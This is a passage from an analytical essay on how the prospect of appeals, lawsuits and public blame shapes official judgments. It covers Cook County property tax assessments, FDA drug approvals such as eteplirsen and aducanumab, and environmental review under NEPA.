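Pappas examined more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023. Owners contested 64 per cent of business valuations, a category that includes larger apartment buildings, and 27 per cent of residential ones. Businesses received about 90 per cent of all the reductions in assessed value, which lowered their taxes by about $3.3 billion. About $1.9 billion of this shifted to homeowners, whose bills were 7 per cent higher than they would have been without appeals. The other $1.4 billion was for properties in special development districts, which collected less tax instead of shifting the burden to other owners.

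This calculation compares the final bills with the bills that the assessor's first valuations would have produced. It cannot show whether the reductions were mistakes. If the assessor had overvalued the businesses, the $1.9 billion was a correction. It also takes the first valuations as given, although an assessor who expected no appeals might have chosen different ones.

Homeowners contested 46 per cent of their valuations in neighbourhoods with a median household income of at least $150,000, but only 11 per cent in those below $50,000. Appeals raised residential bills by about 5 per cent in the richest neighbourhoods and by nearly 10 per cent in the poorest. Lawyers usually take a percentage of the tax saved, so they look for clients with expensive homes. Condominium associations, which are more common in rich areas, often appeal for everyone in the building. Some owners in poorer areas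 also had less reason to appeal, because the assessor had lowered their valuations in 2021.

Hiring a professional did not seem to help. Homeowners who represented themselves won 45 per cent of their appeals, compared with 38 per cent for those with a lawyer or tax representative, perhaps because lawyers bring more weak cases. In revaluation years, appeals lowered the contested valuations by about 7 per cent in white, Black and Latino neighbourhoods alike. The neighbourhoods differed mainly in how many owners appealed.

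In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2021) studied individual homeowners instead of neighbourhoods. They linked national records of sales and assessments to mortgage records that give the seller's race, and compared homes in the same tax district. The assessment ratio was 12.7 per cent higher for Black homeowners than for white ones, and 9.8 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic homeowners combined. As a result, the median minority homeowner paid an extra $300 to $390 in tax each year. Just over half of the inequality arose between neighbourhoods, because assessments respond less to local conditions than market prices do.

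Even within areas of about 1,200 people, minority homeowners had assessment ratios 5 to 6 per cent higher than their neighbours. Assessors rarely know an owner's race, so Avenancio-León and Howard looked for a cause in the appeals. Earlier researchers, including Ross (2017), had found fewer or less successful appeals in neighbourhoods with larger minority populations. In Cook County records, Avenancio-León and Howard found that individual minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and likely to get a smaller reduction if they won. Appeals are therefore a plausible cause of the gap between neighbours, but the gap was measured nationally, and the appeal records come from one county where appeals are exceptionally common.

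Researchers disagree about whether appeals make Cook County's assessments more regressive. According to Avenancio-León and Howard, McMillen (2013) found that appeals brought assessment ratios closer to the official target overall but made them more regressive, largely because the owners of the most overvalued properties did not appeal. In *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, Amornsiripanitch compared single-family homes taxed at the same rate. Owners of expensive homes appealed more often, won more often and got larger reductions, but the differences were small, and appeals left the assessments about as regressive as before. Pappas found much larger differences in appeal rates, partly because she compared neighbourhoods across the whole county and included condominiums.

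### Before anyone appeals

If the first valuations are already regressive, appeals in the same year did not cause this, but the expectation of appeals might have. Amornsiripanitch offers a different explanation, based on national data and a correction for a problem with sale prices.

Houses sometimes sell for more or less than they are worth, which can make accurate assessments look regressive. Suppose an assessor correctly values two identical houses at $200,000 each, but one sells for $180,000 and the other for $220,000. Their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the cheaper house appears to be assessed too high relative to the other. To avoid this, Amornsiripanitch predicted each home's price from other sales in the same census tract, excluding those in its immediate surroundings. Before this correction, a house twice as expensive as another had an estimated ratio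 about 20 per cent lower. After it, the difference was about 5 per cent, which means roughly three-quarters of the apparent regressivity came from noise in the prices.

Amornsiripanitch attributes 40 per cent of the real regressivity to infrequent revaluation and the other 60 per cent to valuation methods that ignore things buyers pay for, especially features of the neighbourhood. When assessors leave old valuations in place, they undervalue the houses whose prices have risen most. To estimate the 60 per cent share, Amornsiripanitch replaced the assessor's figure for each house with its previous sale price, updated using a local price index.

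This shows that assessors could have produced fairer valuations, but not why they didn't. Replacing the assessor's figure with one based on market prices would correct both innocent errors and deliberate undervaluation meant to keep the owners of expensive houses from appealing. Another of Amornsiripanitch's results favours the innocent explanation. Assessments were more regressive where neighbourhood features explained more of the variation in house prices, as we would expect if assessors' models left those features out. Fear of appeals would not obviously produce this pattern.

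Cook County's own history is ambiguous. James Houlihan, an earlier assessor, knew that his office overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones, and he had Berry help build a better model, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment*. But in 2017, when Joseph Berrios was assessor, a newspaper investigation found tens of thousands of business properties whose valuations had not changed at all from one revaluation to the next. An unchanged valuation gives the owner no new reason to appeal, so an office that wanted to avoid appeals might well behave this way, but so might one that was neglecting its work.

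No study seems to have isolated the effect of anticipated appeals on property assessors' first valuations. A researcher could compare similar houses in places where owners appeal at different rates. In neighbourhoods with median incomes below $50,000, for example, homeowners contested 64 per cent of valuations in the northern suburbs in 2022 but only 16 per cent in Chicago in 2021. If assessors try to avoid appeals, their first valuations should be lower, relative to sale prices, where owners are known to appeal more often. The appeal rates would need to come from earlier years, since overvaluation itself causes appeals. Comparing businesses with homes, whose owners appeal less often, would not isolate the effect, because assessors value the two by different methods.

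### The pull of the budget

Assessors may also have a reason to value property too highly. In *Assessing Assessors*, Chen and Cohen (2024) studied Illinois municipalities that voted on local borrowing between 2006 and 2014. About half of the proposals passed, usually by narrow margins, so the places that approved them were probably similar to those that did not. If a municipality had approved at least one proposal in the previous three years, a house's valuation was 5.8 percentage points more likely to rise, an increase of 23 per cent over the average chance, even though market prices had not risen.

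Illinois is one of 36 states that cap residential tax rates, so a local government close to its limit can collect more money if the total valuation rises. Higher valuations would not bring in more money if governments could set any rate they liked. The pressure to raise valuations works against the fear of appeals.

Budget pressure is a poor explanation for regressivity, since a general increase in valuations would leave cheap and expensive houses assessed at the same share of their market value. It could contribute if assessors put the largest increases on owners who are unlikely to object, and they appear to have enough discretion to do this. Chen and Cohen found that the valuations of assessors' own homes grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their neighbours' did.

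### Kaegi's new valuations

Fritz Kaegi defeated Berrios in the 2018 Democratic primary and took office that December. His office introduced and published new valuation models for homes. Pappas cites a University of Chicago analysis showing that in 2023 cheap homes still had higher ratios than expensive ones, though the gap was much smaller than before 2018. In a later study, Berry credited Kaegi with "dramatically reduced" regressivity and $1.9 billion in savings for middle- and lower-income homeowners, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025). Pappas's $1.9 billion figure matches Berry's by coincidence, since Berry compared Kaegi's valuations with the old system and Pappas compared tax bills with and without appeals.

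Kaegi achieved this without any reported change in who could appeal, so the right to appeal had not forced assessments to be as regressive as they were. It is still unknown whether his predecessors tolerated that regressivity because they feared appeals from richer owners.

More accurate valuations did not bring fewer appeals. Impact for Equity's *Appealing to Reason* (2026) reports that the Board of Review handled over 273,000 appeals for the 2024 tax year and over 290,000 for 2025. The group, which campaigns for changes to the appeal system, points to large increases in tax bills and to owners who routinely appeal every year. Shavell's basic model assumes that appeals are costly, but filing with the Board is free, and lawyers who take a share of the savings charge nothing if they lose. Owners therefore have little reason to accept even a correct valuation.

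Kaegi's valuations of business property caused the larger conflict. He raised them by 82.5 per cent in the northern suburbs in 2019, by 55.6 per cent in the southern suburbs in 2020 and by 76.5 per cent in Chicago in 2021. He argued that Berrios had undervalued commercial property throughout the county. Many owners thought he had overcorrected, and they appealed to the Board. In each of the two three-year cycles before 2018, the Board had cut business assessments by a little over $2 billion. It cut them by $7.9 billion in 2018 to 2020 and by $17.3 billion in 2021 to 2023. The Assessor's own reductions for businesses on appeal stayed between about $6 billion and $9 billion per cycle.

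The county president's office hired an outside firm, Josh Myers Valuation Solutions, to examine the dispute. Its December 2024 analysis, which Pappas summarises, reached a different verdict in each region:

| Region | Kaegi's business valuations | After appeals to the Board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago | Too high overall | About right overall, but too low for the most valuable properties |
| Northern suburbs | Too low | Too low |
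| Southern suburbs | About right | Too low |

The Chicago result supports Shavell's defence of appeals, since the Board corrected a real error. But in the suburbs, the Board reduced valuations that were already accurate or too low, as one might expect when almost every appeal asks for a reduction. Neither appeals to the Assessor nor appeals to the Board made business assessments more uniform.

Some of the Board's reductions may have rested on better information than the Assessor had. The Board receives far more data on the income and expenses of business properties, and the Assessor had never formally asked for the records. But owners decide what evidence to submit. Kaegi's office checked 60 appraisals that owners had used in commercial appeals and concluded that most underestimated the property's value, though the sample was small and the office was a party to the dispute.

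We can't tell from these results why Kaegi's first valuations in Chicago were too high. He may have made an honest overestimate, or he may have left room for the cuts he expected from the Board, like the assessor who values a $400,000 house at $470,000.

### The political cost

Kaegi also tried to change the Board's membership. He spent heavily to support a challenger to Larry Rogers Jr., its longest-serving commissioner, but Rogers won the 2024 primary with about 62 per cent of the vote, as Mihalopoulos reported in *Veteran Cook County tax appeals board commissioner holds off challenger*. Another challenger Kaegi backed lost to a sitting commissioner in March 2026 by 55 per cent to 45, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026).

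Kaegi lost his own primary on the same day to Pat Hynes, by 52.5 per cent to 47.5. Hynes had quit Kaegi's office in 2020 and become a township assessor. WTTW News' *Two-Term Incumbent Fritz Kaegi Concedes to Pat Hynes* reports that Hynes had the support of the county Democratic Party, several unions and the association representing owners of downtown office buildings. The property industry celebrated the result, according to The Real Deal (2026). Its representatives argue that inaccurate commercial valuations drive away investment, which eventually raises homeowners' taxes.

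The campaign was mostly about rising tax bills, so opposition from the businesses Kaegi had taxed more heavily does not fully explain his defeat. In 15 neighbourhoods on Chicago's West and South sides, the median homeowner's bill had gone up by an average of 30 per cent. The treasurer's office blamed the falling value of downtown offices since the pandemic, Hynes blamed Kaegi, and Kaegi blamed the Board. Hynes led across the five wards where bills had risen most and, the Daily Herald reported, beat Kaegi by about 35,000 votes in the suburbs. Kaegi narrowly carried the city. Many homeowners would have received even higher bills under the old valuations, but they could see only that their bills had gone up.

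Hynes won the general election on 3 November 2026 and takes office in December. Quig (2026) reports in *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* that he promised "stability" and better relations with the Board during the campaign. Hynes disputes how much homeowners lose when downtown offices fall in value. He said in WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026) that two-thirds of the central business district lies in special development districts, which absorb much of the change. The treasurer's figures partly support him, since $1.4 billion of the $3.3 billion that businesses saved through appeals did not shift onto other taxpayers.

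Hynes's office will soon have to revalue Chicago. If the Board's reductions then shrink, the office may have obtained the Board's data on business income and valued property more accurately, or it may simply have adopted values the Board was likely to accept. Researchers will need sale prices to tell which happened.

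## Drug approval in the United States

Drug regulators, unlike property tax assessors, judge how dangerous something is. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. No one can check the FDA's judgment against a later sale price, as they can with an assessor's. Doctors learn a good deal about the side effects of drugs that reach the market, but hardly anything about what a refused or delayed drug would have done for their patients.

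### Visible and invisible victims

Critics have argued for decades that this makes the FDA too cautious. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year but kill 50 people through a rare side effect. Delaying approval by a year would then cause a net loss of 950 lives. If the agency approves the drug, the families and doctors of the 50 who die may suspect the cause, but if it waits, nobody can tell which of the patients who died that year the drug would have saved. An official who fears blame has more to lose by approving (C exceeds R in the threshold formula), and so will restrict drugs that should be approved.

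Much of the support for this claim is anecdotal. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, worked on the application for human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* recounts this story and gives Miller's example of a visible mistake, the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which temporarily paralysed a small number of people and led the press and Congress to attack the agency. But the FDA approved the insulin in 1982, about five months after receiving the application, so in this case the fear did not prevent a quick approval.

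The FDA learned a similar lesson from thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative off the American market in the early 1960s, before it was known to cause severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* argues that her colleagues learned to favor delay, because reviewers don't get medals for the lives they save by approving a drug quickly. The institute campaigns for lighter regulation, but its point about incentives is plausible.

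### Patients who know what they are waiting for

Some victims of delay know that a drug they need is awaiting approval, and they can press the FDA to act faster. A healthy person who will have a heart attack in three years doesn't know which unapproved drug might have prevented it, but parents whose son has a fatal muscle disease may know the name of the experimental drug and the date of the FDA's decision, and may lobby their senator. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments.

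The political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for the effect of this pressure in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). After adjusting for many clinical factors, he found that the FDA reviewed a drug faster if the disease it treated had more press coverage, or if the richest organisation representing people with the disease had more money. The number of such organisations also mattered, though not proportionally. The party and ideology of the president and Congress seemed to make no difference.

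Carpenter argues that the FDA's power depends on its reputation. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of his 2010 book on the agency, describes the audiences the FDA needs to satisfy: the public, Congress, scientists and the drug industry. A delay does the agency little harm if nobody important notices it, but a great deal if a rich patient group and several newspapers are tracking it.

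Press coverage and donations may also be greater for diseases where new treatments are especially valuable, and controlling for clinical factors cannot fully rule this out. A shorter review is not necessarily more lenient, since the FDA may review a good application ahead of others.

Patients can also speak at meetings of the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who vote on difficult applications. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), the great majority of speakers support approval, and nearly half report some conflict of interest. People whom an approved drug will harm have no reason to attend, because they don't yet know it will harm them.

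### Appeals that seldom reach a judge

A company whose application fails receives a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. It can fix them and apply again, or it can appeal to the official one level above whoever signed the letter, and then to the next level up. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. Sarepta Therapeutics appealed in 2019 after the agency refused golodirsen, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over risks of infection and kidney damage. The head of the Office of New Drugs granted the appeal, and the FDA approved the drug less than four months after refusing it.

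Going to court takes much longer. The letter is not a final decision, so the company has to ask for a formal hearing and wait for a final order before it can sue. Judges usually defer to the agency on scientific questions, and most companies will need the same agency's approval for their next drug. Vanda Pharmaceuticals persisted with an application to sell its sleep drug for jet lag. In August 2025, six years after the refusal letter, a federal appeals court set aside the FDA's decision to reject the application without a hearing, but it did not rule that the drug worked.

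People who object to an approval have even less chance in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a suit by doctors who wanted tighter limits on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the doctors had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. The formal right to challenge the FDA is therefore useful almost only against refusals, though companies seldom take those to court. Publicity and political pressure probably matter more than formal challenges.

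Even strong pressure does not always sway regulators. Dilek and colleagues read 5,239 pages of internal FDA documents for *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026). According to epocrates' *Science, not ideology, steered FDA's mifepristone policy* (2026), the agency's decisions at five turning points between 2011 and 2021 followed the safety data and the recommendations of its staff scientists, with little sign of political influence. Officials rarely write down that they are afraid, so such documents may understate the pressure.

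### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline, now six months for urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. Anyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that the main penalty for doing so is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups.

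Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its review deadline as at any other time (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14 per cent were later taken off the market for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning (the strongest kind on an American drug label), compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

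The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five of the warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The first group's risk was now three times the second's, down from nearly five times. These were only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change the result. In the FDA's figures, drugs approved just before the deadline also had somewhat more withdrawals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

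Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and showed convincingly that deadlines change when drugs are approved. Urgently needed drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and there was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak in their approvals moved too.

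The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The difference may also partly reflect difficult drugs taking longer to review, so that the FDA approves them nearer the deadline than easy ones. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of them presumably difficult too, but it mixes them with the easy ones. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the paper contained data errors and omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or significant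 link between approval just before the deadline and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also defended the agency in 2008.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that deadlines push the FDA towards approval. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, as Janet Woodcock, then its drug chief, pointed out. Carpenter and colleagues left refused drugs out of their data. They suspected that reviewers had run short of time to consult outside experts and write careful warnings. If they were right, deadline pressure made the analysis worse but didn't necessarily change the standard for approval.

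### How many useless drugs should pass?

Judging whether the FDA is too cautious requires an estimate of how cautious it should be. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated one for trials that compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Statisticians summarise the difference between the two groups of patients in a number, Z. By convention, the trial succeeds if Z is above 1.96, a threshold that 2.5 per cent of useless drugs would pass by chance. A lower threshold would let through more useless drugs but also more good ones.

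The best bar depends on the harm done by each error. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from refusing a drug that works. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using national figures on injuries from medical treatment, and estimated c₂ from the severity of the disease:

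c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of patients).

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly. The model assumes an even chance that the drug works. It also counts the harm done during the trial, when volunteers may be taking a useless drug and other patients may be waiting for a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo then found the trial size and the threshold for Z that together minimise expected harm.

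For a trial of any given size, their assumptions imply that the best bar is

z = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d,

where d is the average value of Z for a drug that works. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.8 and z about 0.6. A useless drug would clear that bar about 28 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, d is about 4.3 and z is about 2.25, so only 1.2 per cent of useless drugs would pass.

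| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each group | Best false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues conclude that the usual 2.5 per cent is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for milder ones.

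The second half of that conclusion depends on running a larger trial. Under the same assumptions, a conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug would have 1,345 patients in each group. With that number, the formula gives an optimal false-positive rate of about 4 per cent for prostate cancer, more lenient than the usual rule. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the conventional trial would be optimal only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied.

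The model leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs, and the chance that companies would run weaker trials if the FDA accepted weaker results. It also treats side effects as equally harmful for every drug. Even if the usual rule is too strict, this doesn't show that fear of blame is the cause. The 2.5 per cent rate is a convention that Montazerhodjat and Lo trace to manufacturing, and one rule for all diseases is bound to be wrong for some.

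The FDA has since moved towards more flexible statistical methods. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. It had published similar guidance for medical devices in 2010 but held off on doing so for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Earlier evidence can change the estimated chance that a drug works, but someone still has to decide how bad each error would be.

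### Eteplirsen

For serious diseases, the FDA can already accept less direct evidence through "accelerated approval". A company only has to show that its drug changes something measurable, such as the level of a protein, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It then has to confirm the benefit in further trials. The FDA granted two of the most disputed approvals of the past decade this way.

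Eteplirsen is another of Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. It mostly affects boys, who lose the ability to walk and usually die young. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 patients, and the company relied heavily on comparing them with untreated boys from other studies. At an advisory committee meeting in April 2016, dozens of patients, parents and doctors urged approval, and some of the boys described what they could still do. The committee voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to predict a benefit, and 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that it had not shown the drug to be effective.

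The FDA's own reviewers agreed with the majority. In a later set of muscle samples from 12 boys, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level after 48 weeks. The reviewers doubted that such a small increase would help anyone. Woodcock, still head of the drug centre, thought it was reasonably likely to help and overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had opposed approval, filed an internal appeal against her decision. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

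It is hard to say how much the families' campaign influenced Woodcock. She had argued that the agency should be flexible about rare, fatal diseases, and the families had relevant knowledge of how much a small improvement mattered to them. But she had also told colleagues that Sarepta needed an approval to raise money for further research, and a company's need for money is not evidence that its drug works.

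Sarepta charged about $300,000 a year for a typical patient. It later won accelerated approval for golodirsen and a third drug of the same type, again based on dystrophin levels. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the trial meant to confirm the benefits of these two later drugs had missed its main goal, but the company left all three drugs on the market.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had much larger trials, but their results conflicted. The company stopped two nearly identical studies in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. More complete data showed that high-dose patients in one trial declined about 22 per cent more slowly than those on the placebo, while high-dose patients in the other did no better than the placebo group. About 40 per cent of high-dose patients had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms.

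The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not think the company had shown that it worked. In November 2020, the agency asked an advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, given that the other trial had failed. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The more lenient standard that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for Alzheimer's disease would not have helped the drug much, because the failed trial showed no benefit at all.

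In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, because aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency bypassed the committee by basing its decision on a question it had not asked them, which was whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. It had told members that it was not relying on amyloid in this way. The Alzheimer's Association, a large and wealthy patient organisation, had campaigned for approval.

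This time, three advisory committee members resigned over the approval. Ramachandran (2022) told a House committee that the decision had exposed longstanding problems at the agency, and two House committees investigated the agency's unusually close work with Biogen. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen soon halved the price from $56,000 a year, but few patients ever took the drug. The company announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

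The critics of aducanumab were mostly doctors, academics and politicians, not injured patients. They could cite published trial data, and Medicare faced an enormous bill. The cost of wrongly approving the drug was visible before anyone could have known whom it had harmed. Eteplirsen was at least as expensive per patient, but far fewer people needed it, and no comparable coalition formed against it.

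### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Sarepta also sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne. Two teenagers who had taken it died of liver failure, as did a patient in a trial of a related treatment. The FDA then asked the company, on 18 July 2025, to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused, then agreed. Families protested, and conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine and gene therapy centre. On 28 July the agency said that boys who could still walk could receive the drug again. Prasad resigned the next day and returned within two weeks.

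The FDA said it relented because it had investigated the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil and found no link to the drug. Both teenagers who died of liver failure had already lost the ability to walk, so the narrower restriction was defensible on the evidence. Because of the timing, outsiders cannot tell how much the protests influenced the decision, but any official at the agency could see what had happened to Prasad.

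About six months later, Prasad opposed a larger company in a similar dispute. On 3 February 2026 he signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine. In a trial of 40,000 people, the vaccine had worked better than a standard flu shot in adults aged 50 and over, according to PBS News' *Moderna says FDA will now consider its new mRNA flu shot* (2026). Prasad objected to the vaccine Moderna had chosen for the comparison. The FDA had previously indicated support for the trial's findings, according to CIDRAP's *Double-reverse*.

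Moderna announced the refusal publicly, and drug companies and public health groups protested. About a week after the announcement, following a meeting with the company, the agency agreed to review the vaccine and set a target decision date of 5 August, as Osman (2026) reported in *FDA Backtracks On Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Refusal*. Under the new plan, Moderna applied for full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people.

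The protest may have corrected a mistake. CIDRAP's opinion article *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* called Prasad's reasons flimsy. Prasad may also have been under pressure to refuse, because he served under a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had attacked vaccines for years. Moderna had to change its application before the FDA would accept it, and agreeing to review a vaccine is much less than approving it. But Moderna still got a quick reversal even though few patient groups campaign for flu vaccines, which suggests that a company with enough allies doesn't need such a group's support.

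### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies published since 1990. When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees, it was usually the more cautious, according to Craven's (2026) summary in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*. Several of the studies linked press coverage and wealthier patient groups to faster approval. But two-thirds of the 15 studies measured only the speed of approval, so they can't show whether the FDA approved drugs it would otherwise have refused.

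The FDA most likely leans towards caution when the people a drug would help don't know that they would benefit. It is probably less cautious, or even lenient, when an organised group is waiting for a particular drug. It would usually be cautious about drugs that prevent disease in healthy people and lenient about treatments for fatal childhood diseases. This is an inference from incentives, review times and a few prominent cases, because nobody has measured the FDA's decision threshold for each disease.

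The patients with the most severe diseases are not always the best organised. On Isakov and colleagues' figures, pancreatic cancer has the strongest case for leniency, but most patients die too soon to spend years lobbying. Huntington's disease is also fatal, but it progresses slowly and runs in families, so relatives have time and a personal reason to campaign. In late 2025 the company uniQure said that the FDA had gone back on an understanding about the evidence it would accept for a Huntington's gene therapy. The following July, in *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, Cover (2026) accused the agency of stalling treatments for rare diseases. In October the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the plan might leave investors with less of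 a "guessing game".

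## Environmental review and chemical regulation in the United States

Drug companies seldom take the FDA to court, but lawsuits are routine in American environmental regulation. Environmental groups usually bring the suit when a federal agency approves a pipeline or a logging plan, while companies that make or use a chemical usually bring it when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts that chemical. In the threshold formula, C is high for the official who approves the pipeline, and R is high for the official who restricts the chemical. If lawsuits skew risk judgments, the official reviewing the pipeline should be too cautious and the official reviewing the chemical too lenient.

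### What the law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. The requirement covers an agency's own projects and its decisions to fund or permit other people's, so a private solar farm on federal land needs a review. NEPA doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option, so it may approve a mine it expects to ruin a river, provided it has first examined the damage and the alternatives. In a 1989 ruling quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the Supreme Court said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

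How much study an action needs depends on a risk judgment. If the action is of a type that normally does no significant harm, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion", which usually takes little work. If the agency is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment, and can stop there if it finds no significant impact. If it expects significant effects, it has to publish a draft of a full environmental impact statement, answer the public's comments and publish a final version. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that the Department of Energy's assessments between 2003 and 2012 averaged $110,000 and 13 months, while its impact statements averaged $5.8 million and 33 months.

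### Why the statements grew

Congress apparently expected environmental impact statements to be short, according to *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Hudson, 2023), which defends the law (NEPA) against would-be reformers. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most under 15 pages. That July, in a case about nuclear power stations, a federal appeals court ruled that judges would check closely whether agencies had followed NEPA's procedures. Hundreds of lawsuits followed within two years.

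In 1978 the White House office that oversees NEPA recommended limiting final environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. The office later found that 656 final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. Congress wrote the limits into law in 2023, but they do not apply to appendices.

Courts usually accept an agency's findings about the effects it has studied, but they are much less forgiving when it leaves out an effect or an alternative. No one can win a lawsuit by showing that an environmental impact statement was too long. Opponents of a project therefore use the comment period to name things the agency has not studied, and the agency studies them in case a judge later thinks they mattered. Suppose that studying one more topic takes a week and reduces by one percentage point the chance of a court ruling that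 would delay the project by two years. On average, the study prevents slightly more than a week of delay, so it saves a little time even if the topic has no bearing on the decision.

This is litigation-proofing, and it fits the theory that agencies put their effort where a reviewer can see it. Bennon and Wilson cite some direct evidence from an early, unpublished study of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps spent more than twice as much effort on statements for controversial projects as for uncontroversial ones. This may be because controversial projects do more damage and need more study, but it is harder to explain that way why Corps districts that opponents had already sued under NEPA also put in well above the average effort.

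The threat of a lawsuit can also change the project itself. To avoid lawsuits over Boston's "Big Dig" road tunnels, planners signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or compensate for the project's effects. These agreements accounted for half of its total cost. Some of that money presumably paid for real improvements, and some went to groups that took the opportunity to make demands.

### One suit in 450, or one in four

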